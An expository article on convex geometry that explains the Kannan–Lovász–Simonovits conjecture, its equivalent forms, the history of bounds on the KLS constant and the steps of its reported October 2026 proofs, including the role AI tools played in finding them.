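# What the 2026 proof of the Kannan–Lovász–Simonovits conjecture implies for convex geometry and concentration of measure

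## What does the KLS conjecture say?

The Kannan–Lovász–Simonovits (KLS) conjecture concerns how to cut a high-dimensional convex shape into two sizeable pieces with as little cut surface as possible. According to the conjecture, the best flat cut is worse than the best curved cut by at most a constant factor, and the same constant works for every convex shape in every dimension. Ravi Kannan, László Lovász and Miklós Simonovits (1995) posed it in *Isoperimetric Problems for Convex Bodies and a Localization Lemma* while studying algorithms that compute volumes. Three papers proved it in October 2026: *An O(1) Bound for the KLS Constant* (Song and Zhang, 2026), *Presenting a proof of the Kannan-Lovász-Simonovits conjecture* (Bizeul, Klartag and Lehec, 2026), and *A Dimension-Free Bound on the Poincaré Constant of Isotropic Log-Concave Measures* (Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, 2026).

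### The cutting question

A convex body is a bounded set in n-dimensional space, with some interior, that contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. Examples include balls, cubes and simplices (triangles, tetrahedra and their higher-dimensional counterparts). A cut that divides such a body K into two parts is measured by the (n−1)-dimensional area of the interface inside K, divided by the volume of the smaller part. The outer surface of K is not counted. Without dividing by volume, one could make the measure arbitrarily small by cutting off a tiny piece. Quanta Magazine's *Statistics Postdoc Tames Decades-Old Geometry Problem* (2021) illustrates the problem of finding a good cut with an apple to be shared in two halves, where the exposed flesh will turn brown.

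Even in the plane, a curved cut can be shorter than any straight one. In an equilateral triangle of side 1, the shortest straight line that halves the area runs parallel to a side and has length about 0.707. An arc of a circle centred at a corner also halves the area, and its length is about 0.673, about 5 per cent less. In high dimensions the best cut is known only for a handful of bodies, and Lee and Vempala (2018) warn in *The Kannan-Lovász-Simonovits Conjecture* that it can be very far from a hyperplane, the n-dimensional analogue of a flat cut. The advantage of curved cuts might therefore grow with n. The conjecture is that the best flat cut is worse than the best cut of any shape by at most a universal constant factor, meaning one that depends neither on the dimension nor on the body. (The letters c and C below stand for such constants, and their values may change from line to line.)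 The 1995 paper proved only that this factor is at most of order √n, which allows a factor of about ten in dimension 100.

No such result holds without convexity. The standard counterexample is a dumbbell made of two equal balls connected by a tube of radius ε. Cutting the tube at its midpoint exposes an area proportional to ε^(n−1) and leaves half the volume on each side. As ε shrinks, this area goes to zero, although the overall size of the shape barely changes.

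A straight dumbbell can be split at its handle by a flat cut whose area is small relative to the volumes it separates. Flat cuts no longer work this well for a ball inside a larger hollow shell, with one thin bridge connecting the two. Cutting only the bridge separates the ball from the shell with very little area, but any plane that divides the shape also cuts through the shell, and the relative area of that cut does not shrink with the bridge. One-dimensional calculus shows that a convex body has no flat cut of small relative area, once its width is taken into account. Until 2026, nobody could rule out a high-dimensional convex body with a curved cut of small relative area, like the one between the ball and the shell.

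### Log-concave measures and isotropic position

The theorem covers log-concave probability measures, not only convex bodies. A probability measure μ on n-dimensional space is log-concave if it has a density of the form e^(−V), where V is convex and may take the value +∞. The uniform measure on a convex body is log-concave because V is constant on the body and +∞ outside it. The standard Gaussian is also log-concave, with V equal to |x|²/2 plus a constant.

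The larger class is practical to work in because arguments that project or slice measures never leave it. For example, projecting the uniform measure on a triangle onto a line gives a measure, called a marginal, that is not uniform, because the triangle is thicker in some places than in others. The marginal is still log-concave, as are all marginals of log-concave measures, by a classical result of Dinghas, Leindler and Prékopa.

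Comparing measures of different shapes requires a common scale, which the covariance matrix provides. Let X be a random vector with law μ. Its covariance matrix Cov(μ) has entries E[X_i X_j] − E[X_i]E[X_j]. The variance of X in the direction of a unit vector θ is Cov(μ)θ·θ. The largest such variance is the largest eigenvalue of Cov(μ), which is also its operator norm ‖Cov(μ)‖. The measure is isotropic if its mean is zero and its covariance matrix is the identity, so that the variance is 1 in every direction. A suitable affine map (a shift and a linear stretch) makes any log-concave measure with a density isotropic and keeps it log-concave.

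Three isotropic measures will serve as running examples.

- The uniform measure on the cube [−√3, √3]^n. An interval of length L has variance L²/12, so length 2√3 gives variance 1, and the coordinates are independent.
- The uniform measure on the ball of radius √(n+2). In a ball of radius R the variance in each direction is R²/(n+2).
- The product of centred exponentials. Each coordinate is independent of the others and has density e^(−(x+1)) on the half-line from −1 to infinity.

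The cube has diameter √(12n) and the ball 2√(n+2), while the exponential product has unbounded support. All three have standard deviation 1 in every direction, and much of the subject concerns the gap between diameter and standard deviation.

### Three equivalent forms

The KLS statement has a geometric, an analytic and a probabilistic version. All three concern an arbitrary isotropic log-concave measure μ.

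**Isoperimetry.** For a set A, let A_ε be the set of points within distance ε of A. The boundary measure μ⁺(A) is the limit (strictly, the lower limit) of (μ(A_ε) − μ(A))/ε as ε goes to zero. For the uniform measure on K and a reasonably smooth set, this is the area of the interface inside K divided by the volume of K. The first form of KLS is

μ⁺(A) ≥ c · min{μ(A), 1 − μ(A)} for every measurable set A.

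The Cheeger constant h of μ is the infimum, over all sets, of the ratio between a set's boundary measure and the smaller of the masses of the set and its complement, so the inequality is equivalent to h ≥ c. The KLS constant ψ_n is the supremum of 1/h over all isotropic log-concave measures in dimension n, and KLS states that ψ_n stays bounded as n grows. Some older papers use ψ differently. Lee and Vempala wrote ψ for h itself in 2018, and the 1995 paper used it for a close relative of h.

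In isotropic position, the inequality h ≥ c is equivalent to the claim that no cut has a much smaller ratio than the best flat cut, because the best flat cut always has a ratio of order 1. For a cut by a hyperplane perpendicular to θ, the boundary measure and the two masses depend only on the marginal of μ in the direction θ, which is a log-concave density on a line. Lee and Vempala note that if this density has variance σ², its smallest cut ratio is of order 1/σ. The best flat cut is therefore, up to a constant, one perpendicular to the direction of greatest variance, and its ratio is of order 1/√‖Cov(μ)‖, which is of order 1 in isotropic position. The central slice of the cube has ratio 1/√3, about 0.58; for the ball the ratio is close to 0.80 when n is large, and for the exponential product the best ratio among cuts perpendicular to an axis is exactly 1.

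**The Poincaré inequality.** The second form is

Var(f) ≤ C · ∫ |∇f|² dμ for every locally Lipschitz function f,

where the variance is taken under μ. In words, a function with a small rate of change at typical points cannot differ much between distant regions. The dumbbell shows how this could fail. Let f equal −1 on one ball and +1 on the other, and let it climb from one value to the other along the tube. Its variance is close to 1, but its gradient vanishes except on a set of tiny measure, so the right-hand integral is as small as one likes. The smallest C that works for a given μ is its Poincaré constant, C_P(μ), and it is large exactly when there is a bottleneck of this sort.

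The reciprocal 1/C_P is called the spectral gap λ₁, after the spectrum of the measure's Laplace operator, Lf = Δf − ∇V·∇f. For a uniform measure, L is the ordinary Laplacian on an insulated body. Constant functions are eigenfunctions of −L with eigenvalue 0, and for regular measures λ₁ is the next eigenvalue. For the exponential product, the spectrum above 0 is continuous and starts at λ₁. If heat spreads in the body according to ∂f/∂t = Lf, the variance of the temperature falls at least as fast as e^(−2λ₁t). Under KLS, heat in an isotropic convex body therefore evens out at a rate that does not deteriorate as the dimension grows.

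**Concentration.** A function is 1-Lipschitz if its value never changes by more than the distance moved. The third form is that for every 1-Lipschitz f with mean zero under μ,

μ(|f| ≥ t) ≤ 2e^(−ct) for all t > 0.

On the isotropic cube, the values of a 1-Lipschitz function can span an interval of length √(12n), but with overwhelming probability the function lies within a bounded distance of its average, however large n is. The exponential product shows that the tails cannot decay faster than exponentially for the whole class, because its first coordinate x₁ is 1-Lipschitz and exceeds t with probability e^(−(t+1)).

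The three forms are equivalent, possibly with different constants. Bizeul and colleagues credit the equivalence to Cheeger, Buser, Ledoux, Gromov, V. Milman and E. Milman. For any probability measure, isoperimetry implies a Poincaré inequality, which implies exponential concentration. The reverse implications rely on log-concavity, as the dumbbell shows. If its two balls stay fixed while the tube gets thinner, h goes to zero. But the diameter stays bounded, so every 1-Lipschitz function on the dumbbell has bounded range and therefore concentrates, with a constant that doesn't depend on the tube's width. So concentration doesn't rule out a bottleneck in a general shape, and it is rather surprising that it does in a convex one.

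### The form without normalisation

For a log-concave measure that need not be isotropic, the theorem reads

‖Cov(μ)‖ ≤ C_P(μ) ≤ C · ‖Cov(μ)‖.

The left-hand inequality is elementary and holds for every probability measure. For a unit vector θ, the linear function f(x) = x·θ has a gradient of length 1 everywhere, so the Poincaré inequality bounds its variance by C_P(μ). Choosing θ as the direction of greatest variance gives the claim. The right-hand inequality is the difficult one. It is enough to prove it for isotropic measures, because the linear change of variables from an isotropic measure back to μ multiplies the Poincaré constant by at most ‖Cov(μ)‖. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan give an explicit constant, C = 25.

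C_P is defined by an optimisation problem over all functions on an n-dimensional space. By the theorem, it equals the largest eigenvalue of the n × n covariance matrix up to a bounded factor, so linear functions are nearly the worst functions for the Poincaré inequality. E. Milman observed in *On the role of Convexity in Isoperimetry, Spectral-Gap and Concentration* (2007) that KLS is also equivalent to linear functions being essentially the least concentrated among 1-Lipschitz functions. Stretching the isotropic cube by a factor of 10 along one axis, for example, raises the largest variance from 1 to 100. C_P rises by the same factor, since the Poincaré constant of a product measure is the maximum of the Poincaré constants of its factors.

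Before KLS, the diameter was the natural quantity for bounding C_P. Payne and Weinberger proved in 1960 that C_P is at most diam(K)²/π² for the uniform measure on a convex body K, and the constant π² is the best possible. This bound is weak in high dimensions. The squared diameter is of order n for the isotropic ball and cube, and of order n² for the isotropic regular simplex, as Bizeul and colleagues point out. The diameter depends on the most remote points of the body, where there may be hardly any mass in high dimensions, while covariance depends on how the mass is distributed.

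### Where the question came from

The exact volume of a high-dimensional convex body is hard to compute, but a computer can estimate it by sampling random points. One way to sample them is the ball walk. Each step picks a random point in a small ball around the current position and moves there if the point lies inside the body. Otherwise the walk stays put. After enough steps, its position is close to uniformly random. The number of steps needed depends on bottlenecks, because the walk rarely crosses a cut that has a small area but separates two large parts of the body. Dyer, Frieze and Kannan made this link between isoperimetry and volume algorithms in 1989.

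The first useful lower bounds on the isoperimetric coefficient used the diameter d. Dyer and Frieze proved a bound of 2/d, and a long thin cylinder shows that no bound in terms of d alone can do better. But volume algorithms work with fairly round bodies, in or near isotropic position, for which 2/d is weaker than necessary. Kannan and colleagues therefore looked for other measures of size. Their main theorem gives a lower bound of (ln 2)/M₁(K), where M₁(K) is the average distance of a point of K from the centre of gravity. In isotropic position M₁ is at most √n, which gives the √n bound mentioned above. A second theorem in the same paper uses the average length of the longest segment in K centred at a random point. It gives the right order for the isotropic ball but only 1/n for the isotropic simplex, where the first theorem does better.

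Kannan, Lovász and Simonovits conjectured in 1995 that the isoperimetric coefficient of a convex body K is of order 1/√α(K), where α(K) is the largest eigenvalue of the body's covariance matrix. They proved an upper bound of 10/√α(K) by considering flat cuts, but the matching lower bound was not proved until 2026.

### Slicing, thin shell and the order of strength

Two other famous questions about convex bodies are closely related to the KLS conjecture. In the slicing problem, Jean Bourgain asked in the 1980s whether every convex body of volume one has a hyperplane section of area at least c, for a universal constant c > 0. An isotropic convex body K has isotropic constant L_K = vol(K)^(−1/n), and a positive answer is equivalent to a universal upper bound on L_K.

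The thin-shell question is whether the length |X| of an isotropic log-concave random vector X in ℝⁿ differs from √n on average by at most a constant independent of n. It grew out of work by Anttila, Ball and Perissinaki and by Bobkov and Koldobsky. If so, most of the mass of a high-dimensional isotropic convex body lies in a spherical shell whose width stays bounded as its radius grows.

KLS is the strongest of the three. Applying the Poincaré inequality to the function |x|² shows that KLS implies the thin-shell statement. Eldan and Klartag (2010) proved in *Approximately gaussian marginals and the hyperplane conjecture* that the thin-shell statement implies a positive answer to the slicing problem. The three problems were solved in the opposite order, weakest first. Kook and Vempala (2025), in *The Localization Method for High-dimensional Inequalities*, date the solution of the slicing problem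 to December 2024 and that of the thin-shell problem to July 2025. Both were settled more than a year before the 2026 proof of KLS.

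## How was it proved in October 2026?

For three decades, mathematicians worked on the KLS conjecture by lowering an upper bound on the KLS constant ψ_n. The bound fell from a power of n to a power of log n, and then, in the first days of October 2026, to a constant independent of n. AI systems found much of the mathematics in those last steps.

### Thirty years of bounds

The original argument of 1995 gave a bound of order √n, and Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan trace what followed. In 2007 Sergey Bobkov related isoperimetry to the fluctuations of the length |X|, and in 2011 Olivier Guédon and Emanuel Milman proved a thin-shell estimate that, combined with his result, improved on √n. In 2013 Ronen Eldan introduced stochastic localization, a random process that turns a measure into ever more concentrated ones, and used it to show that any thin-shell bound yields a KLS bound with only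 a logarithmic loss. Later records use his process or a variant of it. Yin Tat Lee and Santosh Vempala reached n^(1/4), and Yuansi Chen proved a bound that grows more slowly than any fixed positive power of n. Bo'az Klartag and Joseph Lehec then proved a bound that was a power of log n. Arun Jambulapati, Lee and Vempala lowered the power, and Klartag brought it down to 1/2. In July 2026 Letwin reduced it to 1/4 in *The KLS constant is O(log^(1/4) n)*.

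| Date | Authors | ψ_n is at most a constant times |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | Kannan, Lovász and Simonovits | √n |
| 2011 | Bobkov; Guédon and Milman | n^(5/12) |
| 2013 | Eldan; Guédon and Milman | n^(1/3) · √(log n) |
| 2017 | Lee and Vempala | n^(1/4) |
| 2021 | Chen | n^(o(1)) |
| 2022 | Klartag and Lehec | (log n)^5 |
| 2022 | Jambulapati, Lee and Vempala | (log n)^3.2226 |
| 2023 | Klartag | √(log n) |
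| July 2026 | Letwin | (log n)^(1/4) |
| 1 October 2026 | Song and Zhang, version 1 | 4^(log* n) |
| 4 October 2026 | Song and Zhang, version 2; Bizeul and colleagues | 1 |

The function log* n counts how many times one must take the natural logarithm, starting from n, before the result is at most 1. For n = 1,000,000 the successive values are 13.8, 2.63 and 0.97, so log* n is 3. It rises to 4 at about 3.8 million and stays there for every larger number with up to about 1.6 million digits. Because log* n still goes to infinity, a bound of 4^(log* n) leaves the conjecture open. It is also worse than the earlier bound of (log n)^(1/4) in any dimension that could come up in practice, at least if one ignores the unspecified constants in both. In dimension one million, 4^(log* n) is 64 and (log n)^(1/4) is about 1.9. The 4^(log* n) bound mattered because it showed that a power of the logarithm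 was not a natural barrier.

As stochastic localization runs, it adds a quadratic term to the potential V, and the resulting curvature makes a Poincaré inequality easier to prove. A 2023 inequality of Klartag's bounds the Poincaré constant of such a curved measure by the geometric mean of its largest variance and the reciprocal of its curvature. But the largest variance is the top eigenvalue of a random n × n matrix, and it may grow as the curvature builds up. Even with the best control of third moments, the argument keeps that eigenvalue bounded only up to a time of order 1/log n, when the curvature is also of order 1/log n. This gives a bound of order √(log n) on C_P, and its square root is Letwin's bound on ψ_n. The October proofs got past this point by using moments of every order, whereas the earlier argument used the covariance and third moments.

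### Who proved what, and when

In September 2026, Mikulincer and Zadik first proved a special case, a dimension-free Poincaré inequality for isotropic log-concave measures that stay the same when any coordinate changes sign. The cube and the ball have this symmetry, but the exponential product and the simplex do not. The symmetry makes all third moments zero, so a bound on third moments that is hard to prove in general is trivial in this case.

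On 1 October Zhao Song and Xinzhi Zhang posted the first version of their paper, with the bound 4^(log* n). Two papers submitted on 4 October removed the remaining dependence on n and share the credit for the first universal bound, O(1). One was the 140-page second version of Song and Zhang's paper, and the other was a 32-page paper by Pierre Bizeul, Klartag and Lehec. Bizeul and colleagues describe their contribution as the final step of the proof and call a criterion from Song and Zhang's first version crucial.

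Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, both at Amazon, independently obtained C_P ≤ 25. They were finishing their manuscript when Song and Zhang's first version appeared, and they call the two proofs of 4 October concurrent with their own. An earlier version of their argument gave a bound that grew with the dimension, as the fourth root of an iterated logarithm.

All three teams used AI heavily. Bizeul and colleagues credit ChatGPT with most of the proofs and mathematical ideas in their paper, and say their own role was mostly to understand the proofs and improve the exposition. They claim one idea as their own, the added coordinate explained below. They open their introduction by remarking that the conjecture "poses little challenge for contemporary AI tools", given the recent progress on convex bodies.

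Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan report long exchanges with several AI models and set out who contributed what. The authors proposed maximising over the measure and the test function at the same time, and AI helped develop the argument that makes this work. They also suggested splitting a divergence into two orthogonal parts, and AI helped prove the estimate this required. The choice of polynomials for the induction came from a model. The authors write that they checked every argument and take full responsibility.

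The information on the remaining paper is less direct. Zhang (2026) announced the result on 21 October in *Solving a 31-year-old grand challenge in mathematics*, on Microsoft Research's blog, and compared it with the July bound. *ИИ помог доказать 31-летнюю математическую гипотезу многомерной геометрии* (Darth Sahara, 2026), a news item on the Russian technology site iXBT, retells the announcement with details of the method. Several AI agents explored different directions in parallel, and the two researchers judged the intermediate results and chose which to develop. They went through more than 100 approaches. The agents helped to find a promising criterion. The researchers noticed that they could apply it recursively to get a better bound each time, which gave the version with log*. Finally, they showed that the errors from successive rounds shrink fast enough for their sum to stay bounded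 in every dimension.

According to the same account, attempts without human involvement failed with a comparable total budget of tokens (the units of text that a language model processes). Microsoft holds that combining AI's capabilities with the researchers' mathematical intuition was decisive. That may be true for that problem from that starting point, but the paper by Bizeul and colleagues suggests that once the criterion was public, a model could supply most of the rest.

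Bizeul and colleagues wrote out a full proof of the Song–Zhang criterion instead of citing it, so three specialists in the field have reworked that part line by line. Darth Sahara also mentions a formalisation in Lean 4, a language in which a computer verifies each step of a proof, but does not name its creators or say which of the proofs it covers. Having several proofs is further evidence that the result is correct, though they are not wholly independent, because the proof by Bizeul and colleagues and the one by Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan start from the same inequality for quadratic functions.

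### From quadratic functions to third moments

The rest of this account follows the shorter of the two proofs of 4 October, which has four steps, up to the bound on C_P. Let X be a random vector with an isotropic log-concave law μ. If T is a matrix or a tensor (an array of numbers with any number of indices), |T| is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

The starting point is an inequality that Letwin proved in July. For every symmetric matrix M,

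Var(MX·X) ≤ 8|M|².

The gradient of the function MX·X has mean square 4|M|², so this is the Poincaré inequality for quadratic functions, with constant 2. It generalises the thin-shell theorem, and its proof modifies a proof of that theorem by Chen and Klartag.

For a vector u, let T_u be the n × n matrix with entries E[(X·u) X_i X_j]. These are the third moments of X with one of the three directions fixed. The first step is to show that

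|T_u|² ≤ 8|u|².

For any symmetric matrix M with |M| = 1, the sum of the entrywise products of M and T_u is E[(X·u)(MX·X)]. Because X·u has mean zero, this is the covariance of X·u and MX·X. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, it is at most the product of their standard deviations, which are |u| for X·u and at most √8 for MX·X. When M is T_u divided by |T_u|, the sum equals |T_u|, so |T_u| ≤ √8 |u|, as claimed.

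Although the matrix T_u has n² entries, the sum of their squares does not grow with n. For the exponential product, T_u is diagonal with entries 2u_i, so |T_u|² is 4|u|², which is half the bound.

### Stochastic localization and the higher moments

The second step extends this bound to all orders. The right objects for this purpose are cumulants, which simplify calculations with moments in the way that logarithms simplify products. Let

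Λ(z) = log ∫ e^(z·x) dμ(x).

The cumulant tensor κ_m is the array of all m-th derivatives of Λ at z = 0. Its first three cases are the mean, the covariance matrix and the third centred moments. Let κ_m(u) be the tensor with m−1 indices that remains when one puts the vector u into one of the m slots, so that κ_3(u) is the matrix T_u. The theorem of Bizeul and colleagues is that, for a universal constant K and every m ≥ 2,

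|κ_m(u)|² ≤ K^(m−1) · ((m−1)!)² · |u|².

The factorial is necessary because a centred exponential variable has m-th cumulant (m−1)!, so for the exponential product |κ_m(u)|² is exactly ((m−1)!)²|u|². By the theorem, no isotropic log-concave measure in any dimension can exceed this example by more than a factor K^(m−1).

The case m = 2 is trivial, because the covariance matrix is the identity, and the third-moment bound covers m = 3. Induction handles the higher orders, and this is where stochastic localization comes in. The process starts at μ and produces a random measure μ_t for each time t > 0. Let a_t and A_t be the mean and covariance matrix of μ_t, let p_t be its density relative to μ, and let B_t be a Brownian motion in n dimensions. The process follows the equation

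dp_t(x) = p_t(x) · ⟨A_t^(−1/2)(x − a_t), dB_t⟩, with p_0 = 1.

At each instant the process multiplies the density by a linear function very close to 1, whose slope points in a random direction. This moves a little weight towards one side of the current mean, and subtracting a_t keeps the total mass at 1. The noise has mean zero, so the density at each point stays the same on average, which means that the average of the possible measures μ_t is still μ.

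The many small linear factors combine into an exponential, so at time t the density p_t is proportional to e^(c·x − Qx·x/2), where c is a random vector and Q is a positive matrix that grows with time. Every μ_t is log-concave, since it is a log-concave measure times a Gaussian factor, and it becomes more concentrated as Q grows. The matrix A_t^(−1/2) in the equation adapts the noise to the current shape of the measure, and this choice makes the expected covariance matrix of μ_t equal to e^(−t) times the identity. If μ is a standard Gaussian, the covariance of μ_t is not random and always equals e^(−t) times the identity.

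Eldan's process suits an induction over cumulants because of how the cumulants of μ_t evolve. The random part of the rate of change of κ_m is κ_(m+1) with the noise in one of its slots, so the size of κ_(m+1) determines how strongly κ_m fluctuates. The steady part is −(mκ_m + L_m), where L_m is a sum of products of two cumulants of orders between 3 and m−1.

Now fix a unit vector u, and let G_m(t) be the squared size of κ_m(u) for the measure μ_t, after a rescaling by A_t^(−1/2) in the other m−1 slots. The square of a fluctuating quantity rises on average by the square of the fluctuation. For this reason κ_(m+1) pushes G_m upward, and the authors show that

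average growth rate of G_m ≥ ½G_(m+1) − Cm²G_m − (a term with L_m).

Integrate this over all times. The energy G_m has a finite total, so it must come arbitrarily close to zero along some sequence of late times, and the inequality becomes

G_m(0) + ½ ∫ E[G_(m+1)] dt ≤ Cm² ∫ E[G_m] dt + (a term with L_m).

The first quantity on the left is |κ_m(u)|² for the original measure, which the theorem bounds. The second is the total energy of the next order, which becomes the known quantity on the right in the next round. The induction starts at order 3, where applying the third-moment bound to μ_t gives G_3(t) ≤ 8A_t u·u. The expectation of this bound is 8e^(−t), so the total energy is at most 8.

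The third-moment bound is also used at every later order, through the term Cm²G_m. The rescaling in the definition of G_m uses the random matrix A_t, whose fluctuations are third cumulants. The argument therefore needs the bound for every measure μ_t that the process might produce, not just for μ. The bound applies to each μ_t because μ_t is log-concave and becomes isotropic after an affine map.

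It remains to bound L_m. Each term in L_m distributes the m slots between two lower cumulants. Let b_m be the claimed bound K^(m−1)((m−1)!)². For a split into groups of sizes a and m−a, with u in the first group, the number of splits is a binomial coefficient. The product of this coefficient and √(b_a · b_(m−a+1)), which bounds the two factors up to a constant, is exactly √b_m for every a. There are m−3 possible values of a, so the sum is of order m√b_m. The inequality multiplies this sum by the square root of the energy of order m, which is at most of order √b_(m−1). Since √b_(m−1) is smaller than √b_m by a factor of (m−1)√K, it cancels the extra factor of m in the sum, and a large enough K closes the induction.

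### An added coordinate

Cumulants describe how averages of linear functions change when one tilts the measure. The third step goes from linear functions to all functions, as the Poincaré inequality requires.

For a vector z, the exponential tilt μ_z is the measure whose density is proportional to e^(z·x) times that of μ. For a function f with finite ‖f‖² = ∫ f² dμ, let F_f(z) be the average of f under μ_z. Let D_d f denote the tensor of all d-th derivatives of F_f at z = 0, divided by d!. The bound to prove is

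|D_d f| ≤ R^d · ‖f‖ for every f and every d ≥ 1,

with a universal constant R. It limits how fast the average of f can change as one tilts the measure.

For a linear function f(x) = v·x, this already follows from the cumulant bound. The average of f under μ_z is v·∇Λ(z), so D_d f equals κ_(d+1)(v)/d!, and the d! cancels the factorial in the bound. Bizeul and colleagues make any other function f linear by adding to the space a coordinate whose value is f(x). They call this a suspension.

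Adding f(X) itself as a coordinate does not work, because the points (X, f(X)) lie on a curved surface and their distribution is not log-concave. Some noise and a large number of copies repair this. Take N independent copies X_1, …, X_N of X and set

S = (N^(−1/2) · [f(X_1) + … + f(X_N)] + η) / σ,

where η is independent noise with density (β/2)e^(−β|s|) and σ² = 1 + 2/β². The vector (S, X_1, …, X_N) has Nn + 1 coordinates. Up to a constant, its potential is

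V(x_1) + … + V(x_N) + β · |σs − N^(−1/2) · [f(x_1) + … + f(x_N)]|.

An absolute value is the larger of a number and its negative, so this potential is the maximum of two functions. In both, f is always multiplied by the small factor β/√N. A standard approximation lets us assume that V has curvature at least a > 0 in every direction and that f has bounded second derivatives. For large N, the curvature of V then exceeds any negative curvature contributed by f, so both functions are convex, and so is their maximum. The enlarged vector is therefore log-concave. It is also isotropic if f has mean 0 and variance 1 and is uncorrelated with the coordinates of X.

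Now apply the cumulant bound of order d+1 to the new vector, with the direction of S in one slot. If the other d slots all belong to the same copy X_i, the cumulants are the entries of D_d f times d!/(σ√N). If they belong to different copies, the cumulants vanish by independence. Summing the squares over N copies cancels the factor 1/N, which leaves

(d!)² · |D_d f|² / σ² ≤ K^d · (d!)².

As β grows, σ tends to 1, which gives the desired bound for this f. A general function also has a linear part, which adds a factor of √2, so the result holds with R = √(2K) for all f.

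The number of copies may have to be enormous, because the approximation may give a tiny curvature a. The size of this number doesn't matter, since K is the same in dimension Nn + 1 as in dimension n. The same argument would have failed if the cumulant bound had grown with dimension, even as slowly as log* n.

### The Song–Zhang criterion

The last step is the criterion from the first version of Song and Zhang's paper. Bizeul and colleagues prove a form of it for centred log-concave measures with smooth, positively curved potential and all variances at most 1. For such a measure μ, if |D_d f| ≤ R^d‖f‖ for every function f and every order d, then the Poincaré constant satisfies C_P(μ) ≤ CR². So if μ has a severe bottleneck, tilting μ must strongly change the average of some function, at some order d.

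The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that the spectral gap λ₁ = 1/C_P is tiny compared with 1/R². Let f be the eigenfunction of the Laplace operator L for λ₁, normalised so that ‖f‖ = 1. Its energy ∫|∇f|² dμ is λ₁. The proof builds a sequence h_1, h_2, … from f as follows.

1. Start with h_1 = f.
2. Take the gradient of h_i and subtract its mean.
3. Apply the inverse of −L to the result, and multiply by a number α_(i+1) chosen so that the energy of h_(i+1) equals the mean square of the centred gradient from the line above.

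Each round adds an index, so h_2 is a vector field, h_3 a field of matrices, and so on. Subtracting the mean is the only step that loses energy, and the loss equals the squared length of the mean gradient, |∫∇h_i dμ|². The curvature of V forces the energy to tend to zero, so there is a first index N after which less than half of the initial energy λ₁ is left. By then the mean gradients have accounted for a loss of more than λ₁/2. The proof reaches a contradiction by showing that they account for much less.

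Integration by parts shows that the first mean gradient equals λ₁∫x f dμ, and its square is at most λ₁² because no variance exceeds 1. For i ≥ 2, the squared mean gradient of h_i is at most 2λ₁ times the squared size of D_1 applied to the centred gradient of h_(i−1). Let W_d be the sum of the squared sizes of D_d over the centred gradients of h_1, …, h_(N−d). The squared mean gradients then add up to at most λ₁² + 2λ₁W_1, so it is enough to show that W_1 is small.

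This is where the higher derivatives help. For any well-behaved function u, integration by parts under the tilted measure gives

F_(−Lu)(z) = z · F_(∇u)(z).

The extra factor z raises the degree by one. Since −Lh_i is a multiple of the centred gradient of h_(i−1), one can replace a derivative of order d at stage i with one of order d+1 at stage i−1, which introduces a factor α_i with α_i² ≤ 2λ₁. After d replacements, the order has doubled from d to 2d and the square has gained a factor of at most (2λ₁)^d, which is very small when λ₁ is small.

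There is a complication, because the identity sees only the symmetric part of a tensor, and the tensors in the sequence are not quite symmetric. Most of the technical work goes into bounding the asymmetry. Bochner's identity, a classical formula that relates second derivatives to the curvature of V, shows that the accumulated defect along the whole sequence is at most λ₁². This is the only place in the proof of the criterion that makes substantial use of log-concavity. A combinatorial lemma then recovers the full tensor from its partial symmetrisation at the cost of a factor 4^d. The outcome is

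W_d ≤ (Cλ₁)^d · W_(2d) + 4d · C^d · λ₁ · R^(2d).

The proof applies this with d = 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, stopping once d reaches N because W_d is then an empty sum. If λ₁R² were at most 1/(100C²), the errors would add up to W_1 ≤ 4(1/100 + 2/100² + 4/100⁴ + …), which is about 0.041. The mean gradients would then account for less than a fifth of λ₁, which is a contradiction because they must account for more than half. So λ₁R² exceeds 1/(100C²), and C_P is at most 100C²R². Since R = √(2K) from the previous step, this bound does not depend on the dimension, and the KLS theorem follows.

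The hypothesis on D_d f implies that F_f extends to an analytic function on a complex ball of radius 1/R. Bizeul and colleagues say they do not know whether complex analysis could prove the criterion directly.

### The variational proof

Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan use no random process. They treat the Poincaré inequality as a question about integration, asking how large a function can be relative to its gradient when the gradient has mean zero. Let J be the operator that recovers the mean-zero function from such a gradient, extended to tensor fields of every order. Splitting the gradient of a test function into its mean and a mean-zero remainder gives C_P ≤ 1 + ‖J‖², so it remains to prove ‖J‖² ≤ 24.

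Integrating a constant repeatedly, with the mean fixed at zero each time, gives polynomials in the classical Appell family. In one dimension, the first three are x, (x² − 1)/2 and (x³ − 3x − E[X³])/6. Let c_d be the largest norm that such a polynomial of degree d can have, for a suitably normalised constant. It is also the smallest number for which |D_d f| ≤ c_d‖f‖ holds for all f, so both proofs need to bound c_d. The variational proof gives the explicit bound c_d² ≤ 30.25 · 22.3^(d−3) for d ≥ 3.

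Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan get it by studying the worst case, instead of using stochastic localization and the added coordinate. Given bounds up to degree k, they form a quotient that compares the coefficient of degree k+1 with that of degree k, and maximise it jointly over all isotropic log-concave measures and all test functions. In a fixed dimension, some pair of measure and test function attains the maximum. They then perturb the measure by a small tilt and a small quadratic term in the potential, the same two changes that Eldan's process makes at random. No perturbation can increase the quotient at its maximum, and this gives an inequality between cumulants.

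The inequality contains a cumulant of order k+2, which is beyond what the induction has established so far. Localization handles the corresponding difficulty by integrating over time. This proof instead uses the test function, which is also at a maximum, so varying it gives a second relation. The cumulants of orders k+1 and k+2 appear there with the same relative weight as in the inequality. The second relation therefore bounds their combination, and the cumulant of order k+2 needs no separate estimate. Each induction step then reduces to an inequality in one real variable.

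They again argue by contradiction to extend the bound from polynomials to arbitrary functions. If ‖J‖² were above 24, the adjoint of J (in effect, its transpose) would increase the squared norm of some unit vector by a factor of more than 24. They apply the adjoint to this vector repeatedly. The curvature of V tends to raise the growth factor from one application to the next, and only the components along constants can counteract this. By the bound on the c_d, those components grow by a factor of at most 22.3 per step, more slowly than the vector itself, so their relative weight shrinks geometrically. The growth factor would therefore eventually rise by at least a fixed amount at every step until it exceeded ‖J‖², which is impossible. The size of the curvature affects only how many steps this takes, so the final bound does not depend on it.

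Every inequality in this argument has explicit numbers, so the resulting constant, 25, is explicit too, whereas the constant in the 32-page proof remains unspecified. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan say that they have not fully optimised the 25 and that refinements may lower it.

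## How large are the Poincaré constant and the spectral gap?

With the explicit constant of Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, one can put numbers into the KLS theorem. For every log-concave measure μ, in any dimension,

‖Cov(μ)‖ ≤ C_P(μ) ≤ 25 · ‖Cov(μ)‖.

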